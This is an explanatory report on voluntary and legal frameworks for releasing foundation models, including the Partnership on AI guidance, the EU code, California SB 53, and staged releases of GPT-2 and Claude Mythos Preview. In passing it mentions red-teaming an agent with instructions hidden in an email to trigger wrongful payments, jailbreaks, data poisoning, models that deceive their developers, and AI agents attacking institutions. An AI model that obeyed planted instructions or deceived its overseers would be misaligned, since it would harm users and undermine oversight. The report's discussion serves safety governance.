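# Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment and Collective Action among AI Developers

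## Background: how foundation models are released and where joint guidance came from

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many different tasks. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Training the strongest models costs so much that only a few companies do it, and each largely decides for itself when to release a new model and on what terms. Since 2022, several of these companies have tried to write common rules for that decision, first among themselves and later with academics and civil society groups. The most detailed early result was the voluntary "Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment: A Framework for Collective Action", which the non-profit Partnership on AI published in October 2023.

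### Foundation models and the parties around them

The Partnership on AI, in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, uses "foundation model" for any model whose functions are general enough to serve in many contexts. Current foundation models are built with deep learning, in which a neural network learns patterns from a very large dataset. A November 2024 checklist, the Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), adds that such models are usually adapted by fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and prompting (instruction in ordinary words). European law uses the term "general-purpose AI" for the same thing.

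A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or beyond the current state of the art, so the label moves whenever a better model appears. Legislators need fixed thresholds and have based them on the amount of computation involved. EU law flags models at 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), while California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

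Industry definitions of "frontier" have also changed. The companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023 reserved the term for models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, according to their joint announcement in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. Read literally, that excluded every model already on the market. The Forum now includes any general-purpose model that outperforms all models widely used for at least 12 months. Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* explains that a wider definition lets more organisations contribute. In 2023, the Partnership on AI listed GPT-4 and Claude in the tier below "frontier", so its fullest set of recommendations was meant for future models.

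Several parties are involved between a model's training and its effects on people. Partnership on AI's 2023 list of these parties ranged from hardware makers to users but left out adapters and hosting services. The organisation addressed those two groups in 2024, according to its *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*.

| Party | What it does |
|---|---|
| Compute, cloud and data suppliers | Supply the hardware, the data-centre services and the training data |
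| Model provider (or developer) | Trains the foundation model and makes it available to others |
| Model adapter | Customises an existing model, for example by fine-tuning it |
| Hosting service | Makes models accessible to others |
| Application developer | Builds products and services on top of a model |
| Users and affected people | Use the product, or live with its results; with a medical system, the doctor and the patient |

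One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains its GPT models, sells access to them and runs ChatGPT on them. The 2023 guidance nevertheless addressed only model providers. The Partnership chose them because they had an outsized effect on everyone further down the chain and, at the time, had neither regulation nor shared practices to follow.

The later additions matter because a provider cannot prevent every harm on its own. To help prevent nonconsensual sexual images of real people, for example, a provider can source its training data responsibly, as the Partnership on AI notes. But if the model's parameters are public, an adapter can still train the model to produce such images, and a hosting service then has to decide whether to carry the adapted model.

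### What a release decision settles

A provider with a new model has to decide whether to release it, when, to whom, and with what safeguards. The choice of who gets access largely determines the safeguards, since some work only while the provider controls the model. People in the field therefore usually classify releases by the kind of access they give.

The most restrictive option is what the Partnership calls closed development, in which only staff and a limited number of outside testers can use the model. The Partnership's 2024 material also uses the term for models that a company builds directly into its own products but never offers separately to anyone. Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites, have long worked this way, and the Partnership expected the practice to spread. Internal use still counts as deployment because a model can do work and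 cause damage inside the company that made it.

With hosted access, outsiders use a model without possessing it, through either a chat website or an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI began offering its models to developers and researchers through an API in June 2020. Every request passes through the provider's systems, so the provider can limit each customer's usage, filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model.

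An open-weight release gives all of that up. The weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, modify it and remove its safeguards. Meta's Llama models are a well-known example. In return, outside researchers can study the model in full and small companies can build on it without asking permission. The Partnership on AI's guidance warns that after such a release, the original developer is in effect unable to decommission the systems that others build with the weights.

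A company may also move through these choices in sequence, starting with internal testing, then opening the service to a small group of customers and finally to everyone. This is called staged release. The Partnership therefore advises providers to consult the guidance again at each stage, and after any update that greatly expands what a model can do, such as adding video to a system that began with text.

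One company's release affects the others. A rival that is still testing has to choose between finishing its tests and keeping its customers, and a serious accident with one model can bring distrust or hurried regulation on the whole industry. An open-weight release also undoes any restrictions other companies have placed on the same capability.

### The first joint statement, June 2022

OpenAI, Cohere of Canada and AI21 Labs of Israel, which all sold access to language models, made the first attempt at common rules on 2 June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT appeared. Their short text, OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), recommends that providers publish rules of use that prohibit harms such as spam and fraud, and enforce them with rate limits, content filters or approval of each application before it goes live. It also recommends that providers evaluate their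 models, work to reduce harmful behaviour and document the remaining weaknesses. They should also tell the public what they learn about safety and misuse, and treat the workers who review model outputs with respect.

The companies based these principles on their experience with APIs, though they hoped the principles would also help developers who released models in other ways. The text reflects that experience, as nearly all of it concerns how to run a service that a company has already decided to offer. The principles do not cover whether to hold a model back or how one company could check that another is following them.

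Anthropic, Google and Microsoft gave statements of support without becoming co-authors. So did Percy Liang, who directed Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, but he also argued that more people from universities, industry and civil society needed to help write such norms, because the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result.

### The Partnership on AI and its guidance

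The Partnership on AI already had the membership for a process of that kind. Technology companies, civil society organisations and academic institutions founded it together, and it gives 2016 as its founding year. Its first funding was multi-year grants from Amazon, Apple, Google and DeepMind, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. Its *Transparency and Governance* describes the arrangements meant to keep those companies from running it. Half of the board's directors must come from non-profit organisations. Directors approve the overall strategy but have no say over the findings of individual projects, and the main corporate contributions are not earmarked for particular programmes.

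These rules guard against direct interference better than against financial dependence on companies. Companies supplied 53% of Partnership on AI's revenue in 2025 and philanthropy supplied 47%, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). The same report lists more than a hundred partners, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC, UNICEF, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include Anthropic, xAI or any of the Chinese companies that train leading models.

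Work on the guidance began in 2022 in Partnership on AI's Safety Critical AI Steering Committee, whose members came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, the American Civil Liberties Union, the philanthropic investor Omidyar Network and several research institutes. Drafting formally began at a workshop the Partnership held with IBM in April 2023. That summer the Partnership issued a public appeal to model providers, *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility*, which promised "Shared Protocols" by October. The White House had just announced voluntary commitments from AI companies. The Partnership welcomed them but argued that turning them into working safeguards would require input from outside the companies as well. It also argued that every provider should pay the same attention to safety, whether it favoured open or closed release. That position allowed Meta, which published its model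 weights, and OpenAI, which did not, to work on the same document.

Madhulika Srikumar, who led the Partnership's work on AI safety, also led the drafting. People from more than 40 institutions took part, and the published text names a working group of 15. Eight of the 15 worked for technology companies (Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), five for research centres and policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, and two for the Partnership itself. None was a government official. The companies that the guidance addresses therefore had a large role in writing it, which probably made it more practical but may also have kept out recommendations they would have refused to follow. Taking part did not commit anyone to the guidance, and a note under the list of names says the text should not be taken as the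 view of any contributor or employer.

The Partnership released the guidance for public comment in London on 24 October 2023, a week before the British government's summit on AI safety. Its announcement (Partnership on AI, 2023) set a deadline of 15 January 2024 for comments and promised a revised version that spring. The text contains 22 guidelines, and how many apply depends on how capable the model is and how widely the provider releases it.

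The Partnership then made a series of additions. Many of the comments concerned open models, where responsibility does not stop with the provider. In April 2024 the Partnership and the code-hosting company GitHub brought 50 experts together to discuss these models, according to Partnership on AI's *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models*. The workshop led to Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024), *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, published in July. In November 2024 the Partnership added three checklists, covering frontier models with hosted access, openly released models a step below the frontier, and frontier models used only inside the company. It timed them to influence the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, then in its first draft. The list of publications on Partnership on AI's *Safe Foundation Model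 Deployment* page ends that month.

### The Frontier Model Forum

While the Partnership was drafting its guidance, four of the companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced their own body, the Frontier Model Forum, on 26 July 2023. The Forum was meant to identify best practices, support safety research and give companies and governments a secure way to share information about risks. According to the Forum's own chronology, Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. These six companies held all the board seats at the end of 2025.

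The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page requires a company to show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale and to have public guidelines for evaluating and reducing their risks. A member must also have review processes that may lead it to delay or suspend a deployment, and must commit to funding the Forum for at least three years. The review condition makes willingness to hold a model back a requirement for membership, but it does not specify when a member must do so.

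Half of the Partnership's board comes from outside business, whereas the Forum's operating board consists entirely of representatives of its member companies, whose fees fund the Forum. The sums are small for companies of this size. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $2 million in FY 2024 and $3 million in FY 2025. Some observers suspected from the start that the Forum was a lobby. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be the first true AI lobby*, described a trade organisation that would help to craft the rules for its own technology. The Forum states that it does no lobbying. It focuses chiefly on severe threats to public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, while the Partnership's guidance also covers bias, working conditions and environmental harm.

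The Forum and the Partnership on AI overlap more than they compete. Five of the Forum's six members, all except Anthropic, also belong to the Partnership, and the Partnership refers providers to the Forum in its checklists for help with evaluating models.

### The position in late 2026

The November 2024 checklist described AI "agents" that would eventually carry out complex tasks across different applications. Leading models now do this routinely, working for long stretches with little supervision. Under the Partnership's scheme, one sign of a frontier model is that it can execute commands or act directly in the world, and a great many commercial products now let models do so.

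A few developers still lead the field, and they have begun to argue publicly about whether to slow down together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a joint slowdown in an essay on 12 September 2026. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported the call. Three days after the essay, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has rejected industry-wide coordination and wants each company to be responsible for the safety of its own products. President Trump has dismissed the safety concerns as a hoax, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and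 Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

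## What the Partnership on AI guidance asks of a developer

A model provider uses the guidance by filling in a short form on the Partnership's website. The provider chooses a model type and a release type, states whether the release is a significant update, and receives a list of guidelines for that combination. Most guidelines include baseline practices, which are the suggested minimum, and recommended practices, which go further.

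### Choosing a category

Partnership on AI sorts foundation models into three types by what they can do, rather than by size or generality alone, which it considers too simple a measure of risk.

| Model type | Signs that a model belongs to it | Examples from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised | Has a narrow, well-defined task; has little use in other contexts; offers less scope for misuse | Music generators |
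| Advanced | Produces text, sound or video that people can hardly tell from the real thing; could help someone impersonate others, spread disinformation or mount a chemical, biological or cyber attack; works in many contexts or with several media | Voice imitation, image and code generators, scientific models, chatbots |
| Frontier | Goes well beyond the current state of the art; uses far more parameters or computation than other models; shows more self-learning than existing AI; executes commands or acts directly in the world | Extremely large models that handle several media |

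On the website, a single sign can be enough to place a model in a type. Partnership on AI's November 2024 checklist for hosted frontier models is a little vaguer, applying the frontier label to models that meet "at least some" of the four signs. A provider whose model falls between two types should choose the more capable one. A narrow model can still count as advanced. For example, a program that only imitates voices belongs in that type because a fraudster could use it to impersonate someone.

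The form then lists four types of release: open release, hosted access, closed development and research release. Research releases are meant for demonstrations, new techniques and fine-tuned versions of existing models. These models are typically less capable and less robust than commercial equivalents, and a company would have to do considerable work before selling anything built on one. The form has no rule for choosing between release types when more than one fits, but a provider that widens access in steps selects the type that matches its current level of access.

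Finally, the provider considers whether it is launching a significant update, which would mean going through the guidelines again. An update is significant if the new version can do far more than the old one, poses risks that need fresh evaluation, or opens up new uses, for instance by connecting to live databases.

The number of guidelines depends heavily on how available the model is. All 22 apply to a frontier model with hosted access, and 13 apply to a frontier research release. A frontier model with open release has no list, only advice to start with staged and restricted access. Ten guidelines apply to a music generator that anyone can download, compared with eight for a frontier model that stays inside the company.

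### The full list, for a frontier model with hosted access

The 22 guidelines fall into four groups. Five are about research and development, six about the period before deployment, four about the period after it, and seven about the model's effects on society.

Before training a model, the provider should forecast what it will be able to do. The provider should then start at a small scale, test for risks at each step and revise the forecast as results come in. Partnership on AI calls this responsible iteration and describes it as a little-explored safeguard. It also includes a limited, experimental deployment before a full one. The provider should also scan for new risks by running experiments to find early signs of dangerous abilities such as persuasion, studying what could happen if someone built the model into an unexpected product, and estimating how likely and how serious each harm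 would be.

The least familiar item is the "pre-systems card". Many companies publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, when they release a model. The provider writes the pre-systems card before research begins, setting out where it intends to get its training data, how it will test the model and evaluate its safety, and who will develop it. Presumably, a company that has put its standards in writing will find it harder to lower them after disappointing results. This only works if somebody else has read the card, but under the baseline, providers submit it to regulators only "where required". Showing it to independent experts is a recommended practice, as is writing a safety case, which here means an argument that the model is safe enough to develop.

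Security also begins at the start of development, because a thief who copies the weights escapes every safeguard the provider adds later. The baseline includes simulated break-ins and tests for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. Under the fifth guideline in this group, on internal governance, the provider should set up structures such as an independent safety board or an ethics review. These should produce rules for release, including when not to release a model.

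Before deployment, the provider's own staff should evaluate the model for unfairness, harmful outputs, new risks and foreseeable misuse. Outside researchers should then run their own tests, with enough access, computing power and time to do so. The provider should also commission red-teaming, in which testers attack the model as an adversary would, and should choose outside testers in a way that rewards them for finding flaws. After each exercise, the provider should address the risks found and adapt its deployment plans. The Partnership admits that robust third-party auditing remains an unsolved problem.

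The provider should then publish a "key ingredient list", which can cover the computation used, the number of parameters, the architecture and the approach to training data. It may leave out details that would be dangerous to publish. It should also report how it and others tested the model, what they found and where the tests fell short. It should give companies that build on the model separate documentation of the model's proper uses and limitations. Finally, it should set terms of use and a policy for enforcing them, check customers' identity or eligibility, limit the rate of use, filter content, and regularly test whether users can get around these safeguards.

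Once the model is in use, the provider should monitor its performance and misuse, including what happens when customers combine it with other models. Employees and outsiders need a secure channel for reporting safety incidents. The provider should notify regulators and partners of critical incidents, and decide in advance what would lead it to restrict a model to fewer uses, suspend all use while it repairs a fault, or retire the model permanently. The last guideline in this group is oddly modest, because its baseline practice is only to take part in joint efforts to agree on standards for reports about how people use and misuse providers' models. Publishing such reports is a recommended practice.

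The seven guidelines on social effects apply throughout the life of the model. Providers should make sure workers who label data and check outputs earn more than the local living wage and can refuse tasks. They should assess the model's effects on human rights before deployment, measure its energy use and carbon emissions, and give users a way to send feedback. They should provide ways to mark images, audio and video as synthetic, and give academics and civil society groups enough access to models and data to inspect them. They should also decide how severe the expected damage to jobs must be before they disclose it, and share the results of their assessments.

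### What changes for closed development

Partnership on AI's checklist for a frontier model in closed development includes eight of the 22 guidelines: risk scanning, responsible iteration, security, internal governance, internal evaluation, red-teaming, fair treatment of data workers and environmental measurement. It omits external evaluation by researchers, public reporting, safeguards against misuse and all the post-deployment guidelines.

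The two versions of the closed list differ in places. The website puts the pre-systems card text under the security heading, which looks like an editing mistake, while the 2024 checklist has proper security practices there and no card. The checklist is stricter about red-teaming because it makes hiring independent testers a baseline practice rather than a recommended one. It also calls for the provider to disclose the findings in line with a public reporting guideline that is no longer in the closed list.

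Dropping most of the safeguards makes sense for a model that a company is still testing and may never release, since there are no customers to protect or inform. It makes much less sense for a model that a company builds into its own products, which may have millions of users. A company could follow the whole checklist without monitoring such a model or reporting an accident with it. The same applies to a model that writes code or does research inside the company, where a failure could damage the company's systems or other people's.

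### An example: an agent that acts on a user's accounts

Suppose a company that sells a chatbot now wants to offer an agent that can read a customer's email, book travel and pay bills through the customer's own accounts. The chatbot belonged to the advanced type. The agent can act directly in the world, which is one of the signs of a frontier model. If the company is unsure whether one sign is enough, the rule for borderline cases also classifies the agent as frontier. Customers will use the agent through the company's own service, so the release type is hosted access. The launch is also a significant update, because acting on accounts creates new uses and risks even if the underlying model has hardly changed. The company's earlier checks on the chatbot are therefore not enough, and it should work through all 22 guidelines.

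| Stage | Baseline practices | Recommended only |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Write the pre-systems card; forecast what the agent will be able to do; give outside researchers access; commission red-teaming; assess effects on human rights and jobs; set up safeguards; run a limited trial | Write a safety case; show the card to independent experts; offer rewards for reported security flaws; share security lessons with the industry |
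| At launch | Publish the key ingredient list, test results and known limitations; publish terms of use; document proper uses for other developers; open a feedback channel | Publish details of internal governance; take extra steps to make sure that users read and understand the terms |
| After launch | Monitor use; receive incident reports; notify regulators and partners of critical incidents; apply the rules on restricting, suspending or retiring the agent | Study real-world effects with outside researchers; contribute anonymised incident data to a shared collection; publish regular reports on use and violations |

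For this product, the limited trial might mean a few hundred volunteers and a low cap on payments. The red team might hide instructions in an email and see whether the agent follows them. If that attack succeeded after launch, the company could restrict the agent by switching off payments while letting it continue to handle calendars. The guidance doesn't include these details, so each company has to work out what a practice means for its own product.

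The right-hand column includes some of the practices that would help most with an agent. A hidden instruction that works on one company's agent may well work on its rivals' too. Under the baseline, the company would tell regulators and its partners about a critical incident, but it would have no reason to warn competitors. If a different firm had built the agent on the company's model, that firm would also have to evaluate its own product, since the 2023 guidelines cover only the base model and the provider's own interfaces.

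The guidelines also set no pass mark. If the red team gets the agent to make a wrongful payment once in every 200 attempts, the company should address the risk and adapt its plans, but the guidelines do not settle whether that rate is low enough for a launch.

### What the guidance leaves to companies

The guidance contains no capability thresholds, so no test result triggers a particular safeguard or rules out a release. The frontier label also moves with the state of the art. Once rivals caught up, a model could drop to the advanced type, which has a shorter list of guidelines, even if it kept a dangerous ability. Several large companies have since written their own thresholds, which vary between companies.

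The company also decides whether to withhold a model. The guidance includes setting rules for when to do so among its baseline practices, but a company could satisfy this with rules so permissive that they would never apply. The guidance has no inspector or penalties, and it does not require companies to publish which practices they follow. A provider could report full compliance based on its own reading of phrases such as "sufficient model access".

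Cooperation between companies is weaker than the subtitle "A Framework for Collective Action" suggests. At least ten of the 22 guidelines include joint work with the wider industry or other laboratories, such as standardising evaluations, sharing security lessons and identifying new threats, but this work is recommended rather than part of the baseline. The clearest exception is the joint effort on standards for transparency reports, which is in the baseline. This is a serious weakness, because sharing a security lesson helps competitors and uses the company's own resources, so it will be one of the first things a company drops under pressure. A company that did only the minimum would run a fairly careful programme of its own but share little with its rivals beyond what it told the public.

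The Partnership on AI intended the guidance as a starting point for further research and more specific tools, not as a complete set of instructions or a substitute for regulation. It expected to revise the guidance, and in *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* it argues that rules for foundation models must be open to revision and must differ by type of model and release, because a research demonstration does not need the same precautions as a service with millions of users. Some providers are research groups, some distribute their models freely and some sell access to them. A strict threshold might have driven some of them away from a voluntary scheme.

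Later experience in Europe supports the point about revision. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a July 2025 statement by the independent experts who led the drafting of the safety rules in the EU's code of practice. They had written the rules for about 5 to 15 providers, but the law behind the code uses a fixed threshold of computation, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. A threshold that the Partnership had fixed in 2023 would probably have become outdated in the same way. Still, someone has to keep revising a document that relies on revision, and the latest addition that the Partnership lists came before agents of the kind in the example were common products. It is also unclear why keeping thresholds flexible should require leaving out verification. The Partnership could have asked companies to publish which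 practices they follow without setting any thresholds.

The only evidence of adoption on the guidance's website is endorsements. Partnership on AI quotes ten supporters, among them Joelle Pineau, then vice president of AI research at Meta, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. All ten had either served on the Partnership's board or belonged to the groups that prepared the guidance, and none reported that their organisation had changed or delayed a release because of it. In one of the more useful comments, Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union called for new regulation urgently but saw a role for the guidance where a model does not yet have a specific use to which existing law would apply. The Partnership also promised to convene a group to apply the guidance and to publish case examples each year. Such examples would be much better evidence than endorsements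 because they would show what a company did differently.

### Comparison with the EU code and California's SB 53

Since 2023, several of the same practices have become law or part of an official code. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" (very large-scale) risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to meet these requirements. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not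 on the list. The EU's AI Office can enforce the underlying rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for older ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. It applies to developers that train models above the state's computation threshold and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

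| Practice | Partnership guidance (hosted frontier model) | EU code (safety and security chapter) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a model back | The company writes its own rules on when not to release | The company defines measurable risk tiers and proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable | Large developers publish how they set risk thresholds and must follow their own framework |
| Outside evaluation | Baseline practice | Signatories must arrange it, unless the model is no riskier than an earlier safe one or they can find no qualified evaluator | No duty to arrange it; large developers disclose how far they involved outsiders |
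| Reporting at launch | Key ingredient list, test methods, results and limitations, all public | Full report to the AI Office; public summary where systemic risk makes it necessary | Public report; large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Incident reports | To regulators and partners, with no deadline | To the AI Office within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | To the state within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
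| Monitoring after launch | Continuous, by the company | Continuous, with free access for outside evaluators | No general duty |
| Models in internal use | Eight guidelines, with no regular safety report to a regulator | Risk assessment during development and use, but a report only when the model reaches the market | Large developers send the state a risk summary every three months |

The EU code has the strictest rules on holding a model back. Signatories must include at least one risk tier that the model has not yet reached, and must add a safety margin in case tests missed something. If the risks are unacceptable, they must restrict the model, withdraw it or keep it off the market until they have reduced them. Companies still write the tiers and judge whether a risk is acceptable, but they must justify their decision in detail to the AI Office, and the Partnership's baseline has no comparable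 requirement.

SB 53 instead makes a company's own promises binding. A large developer that breaks its published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. For companies that spend billions on a model, a fine that size matters mainly for the publicity, and a company with a vague framework has few specific commitments to break. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) called the law "foundational but limited" and found that it matched ten principles of AI governance only partly or vaguely.

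The Partnership's guidance calls for giving outside evaluators sufficient access and time, but leaves the details open. The EU code is more specific. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so evaluators can see what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. After launch, a signatory to the code may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules when they publish their findings, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. California's legislators had planned to require independent audits from 2030, but dropped this to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

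The Partnership asks developers to publish more technical information than SB 53 or the EU code does. A transparency report under SB 53 covers details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. The report need not state how much computation or what data went into the model. EU signatories must keep a detailed description of the architecture, but they give it to the AI Office on request rather than publishing it. The guidance also asks for a living wage for data workers and disclosure of expected damage to jobs, and neither SB 53 nor the EU code's safety chapter has anything similar.

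All three documents cover incident reporting, but they would treat the agent in the example differently. If the agent emptied a customer's bank account, SB 53 would normally require no report. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths and injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm on a catastrophic scale (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage), and models that deceive their developer in ways that raise catastrophic risk. Under the EU code, the loss might count as serious harm to property, which must be reported within 15 days. If the agent broke into another company's systems, the EU code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches would apply. Under the Partnership's guidance, the company would decide for itself whether either event was critical.

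SB 53 requires more than either the guidance or the EU code for models in internal use. The EU code covers these models in principle, but its main report is due only when a model reaches the market. Under SB 53, California's large developers must send regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The public cannot see these summaries because the law exempts them from the state's public records rules.

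California has already begun to go beyond SB 53. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). In November, after AI agents had attacked governments, banks and companies, an expert panel that Newsom had convened recommended much stronger measures, including baseline state standards and mandatory independent testing through every stage of training and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The recommendations would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and let officials order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill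 switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

That last proposal would let the state decide some of what the Partnership left to companies' own rules on suspending and retiring models. The state currently has no such power, and the recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026. An executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025 to discourage state regulation of AI also threatens SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called that approach "outrageous" while Congress was doing nothing to regulate AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

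## Staged, restricted and open release

The Partnership on AI advises companies to widen access to their strongest models in steps, but leaves the companies to decide what the steps are. Staged release gives a company time to find problems while only a few people have the model, and everyone else time to prepare. It also costs the company sales, and much of the benefit disappears once a rival offers the same capability without those limits.

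### How staged release works

A company that plans a staged release has to decide who gets access to the model and in what order. Its own staff usually come first, then hired testers, then trusted customers or researchers. The company also has to decide what to measure during the early stages, which might include attempts at misuse, successful attacks on the safeguards, or harmless requests that the safeguards block by mistake. Then it needs a condition for letting more people in, which can be a date, a test result or management's judgement that the risk is acceptable. The process ends when the company opens the model to everyone, decides to keep it restricted or withdraws it.

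Companies also differ in whether they stage a release by model size or by who gets access. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, smallest first, and let anyone download each one. Anthropic gave a few organisations access to the full Claude Mythos Preview and later extended access to more. For companies that intend to publish a model's weights, Partnership on AI suggests offering hosted access first and watching for new risks. Another option is to publish other components and keep the weights private. With either approach, someone could steal or leak the weights during the restricted stage.

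The weakest part of a staged release is usually the condition for widening access. Unless a company sets a measurable condition in advance that it could fail to meet, it can always conclude that the time has come. OpenAI and Anthropic both judged for themselves when to widen access.

### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs in fairly convincing English, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk. It therefore published only the smallest version at first, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the larger versions and the training data. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million on 20 August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November.

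Meanwhile, OpenAI shared the larger versions with selected researchers, who studied how people might misuse them. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) describes the results. In surveys by Cornell University researchers, readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next size down. Releasing the full model therefore seemed to add little risk. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, a rate it considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the versions already public.

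Meanwhile, others were replicating the model. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had built his own version and would publish it, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. On 22 August two Brown University graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-size model trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI withheld its own full-size model for another 75 days, and explained in November that it had wanted to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

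The delay produced research that OpenAI might not have commissioned otherwise. It is much harder to tell whether it prevented any harm, because the lack of misuse could mean that the precautions worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The danger was more concrete in early April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at programming that it could find and exploit weaknesses in other people's software. It had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. In tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025.

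Anthropic restricted the model to a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

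On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that checking, disclosing and repairing them had become the slow part. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the most advanced tools. With about 200 partners, Glasswing could protect widely used software, but most defenders still lacked access to those tools.

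General release required safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. In the 2 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet. On 9 June, it declared its new safeguards robust enough and released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, ending a restriction on that class that had lasted about two months. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had moved from believing that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

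Anthropic had evidence for its decision. Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a "universal jailbreak", which gets round the safeguards for a whole class of harmful requests, and had found none. But Anthropic also disclosed that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. The company had not published a pass mark in April, so outsiders had no fixed standard for judging these results.

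In April, without waiting for Anthropic, OpenAI offered thousands of developers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model fine-tuned for defensive security work, as Neowin reported. Later that month it released the stronger GPT-5.5 to the public with standard safeguards. Verified defenders could apply for a version that refused fewer security requests, and from 7 May those protecting critical infrastructure could apply for an even more permissive one, GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to be more willing to help, rather than much more capable.

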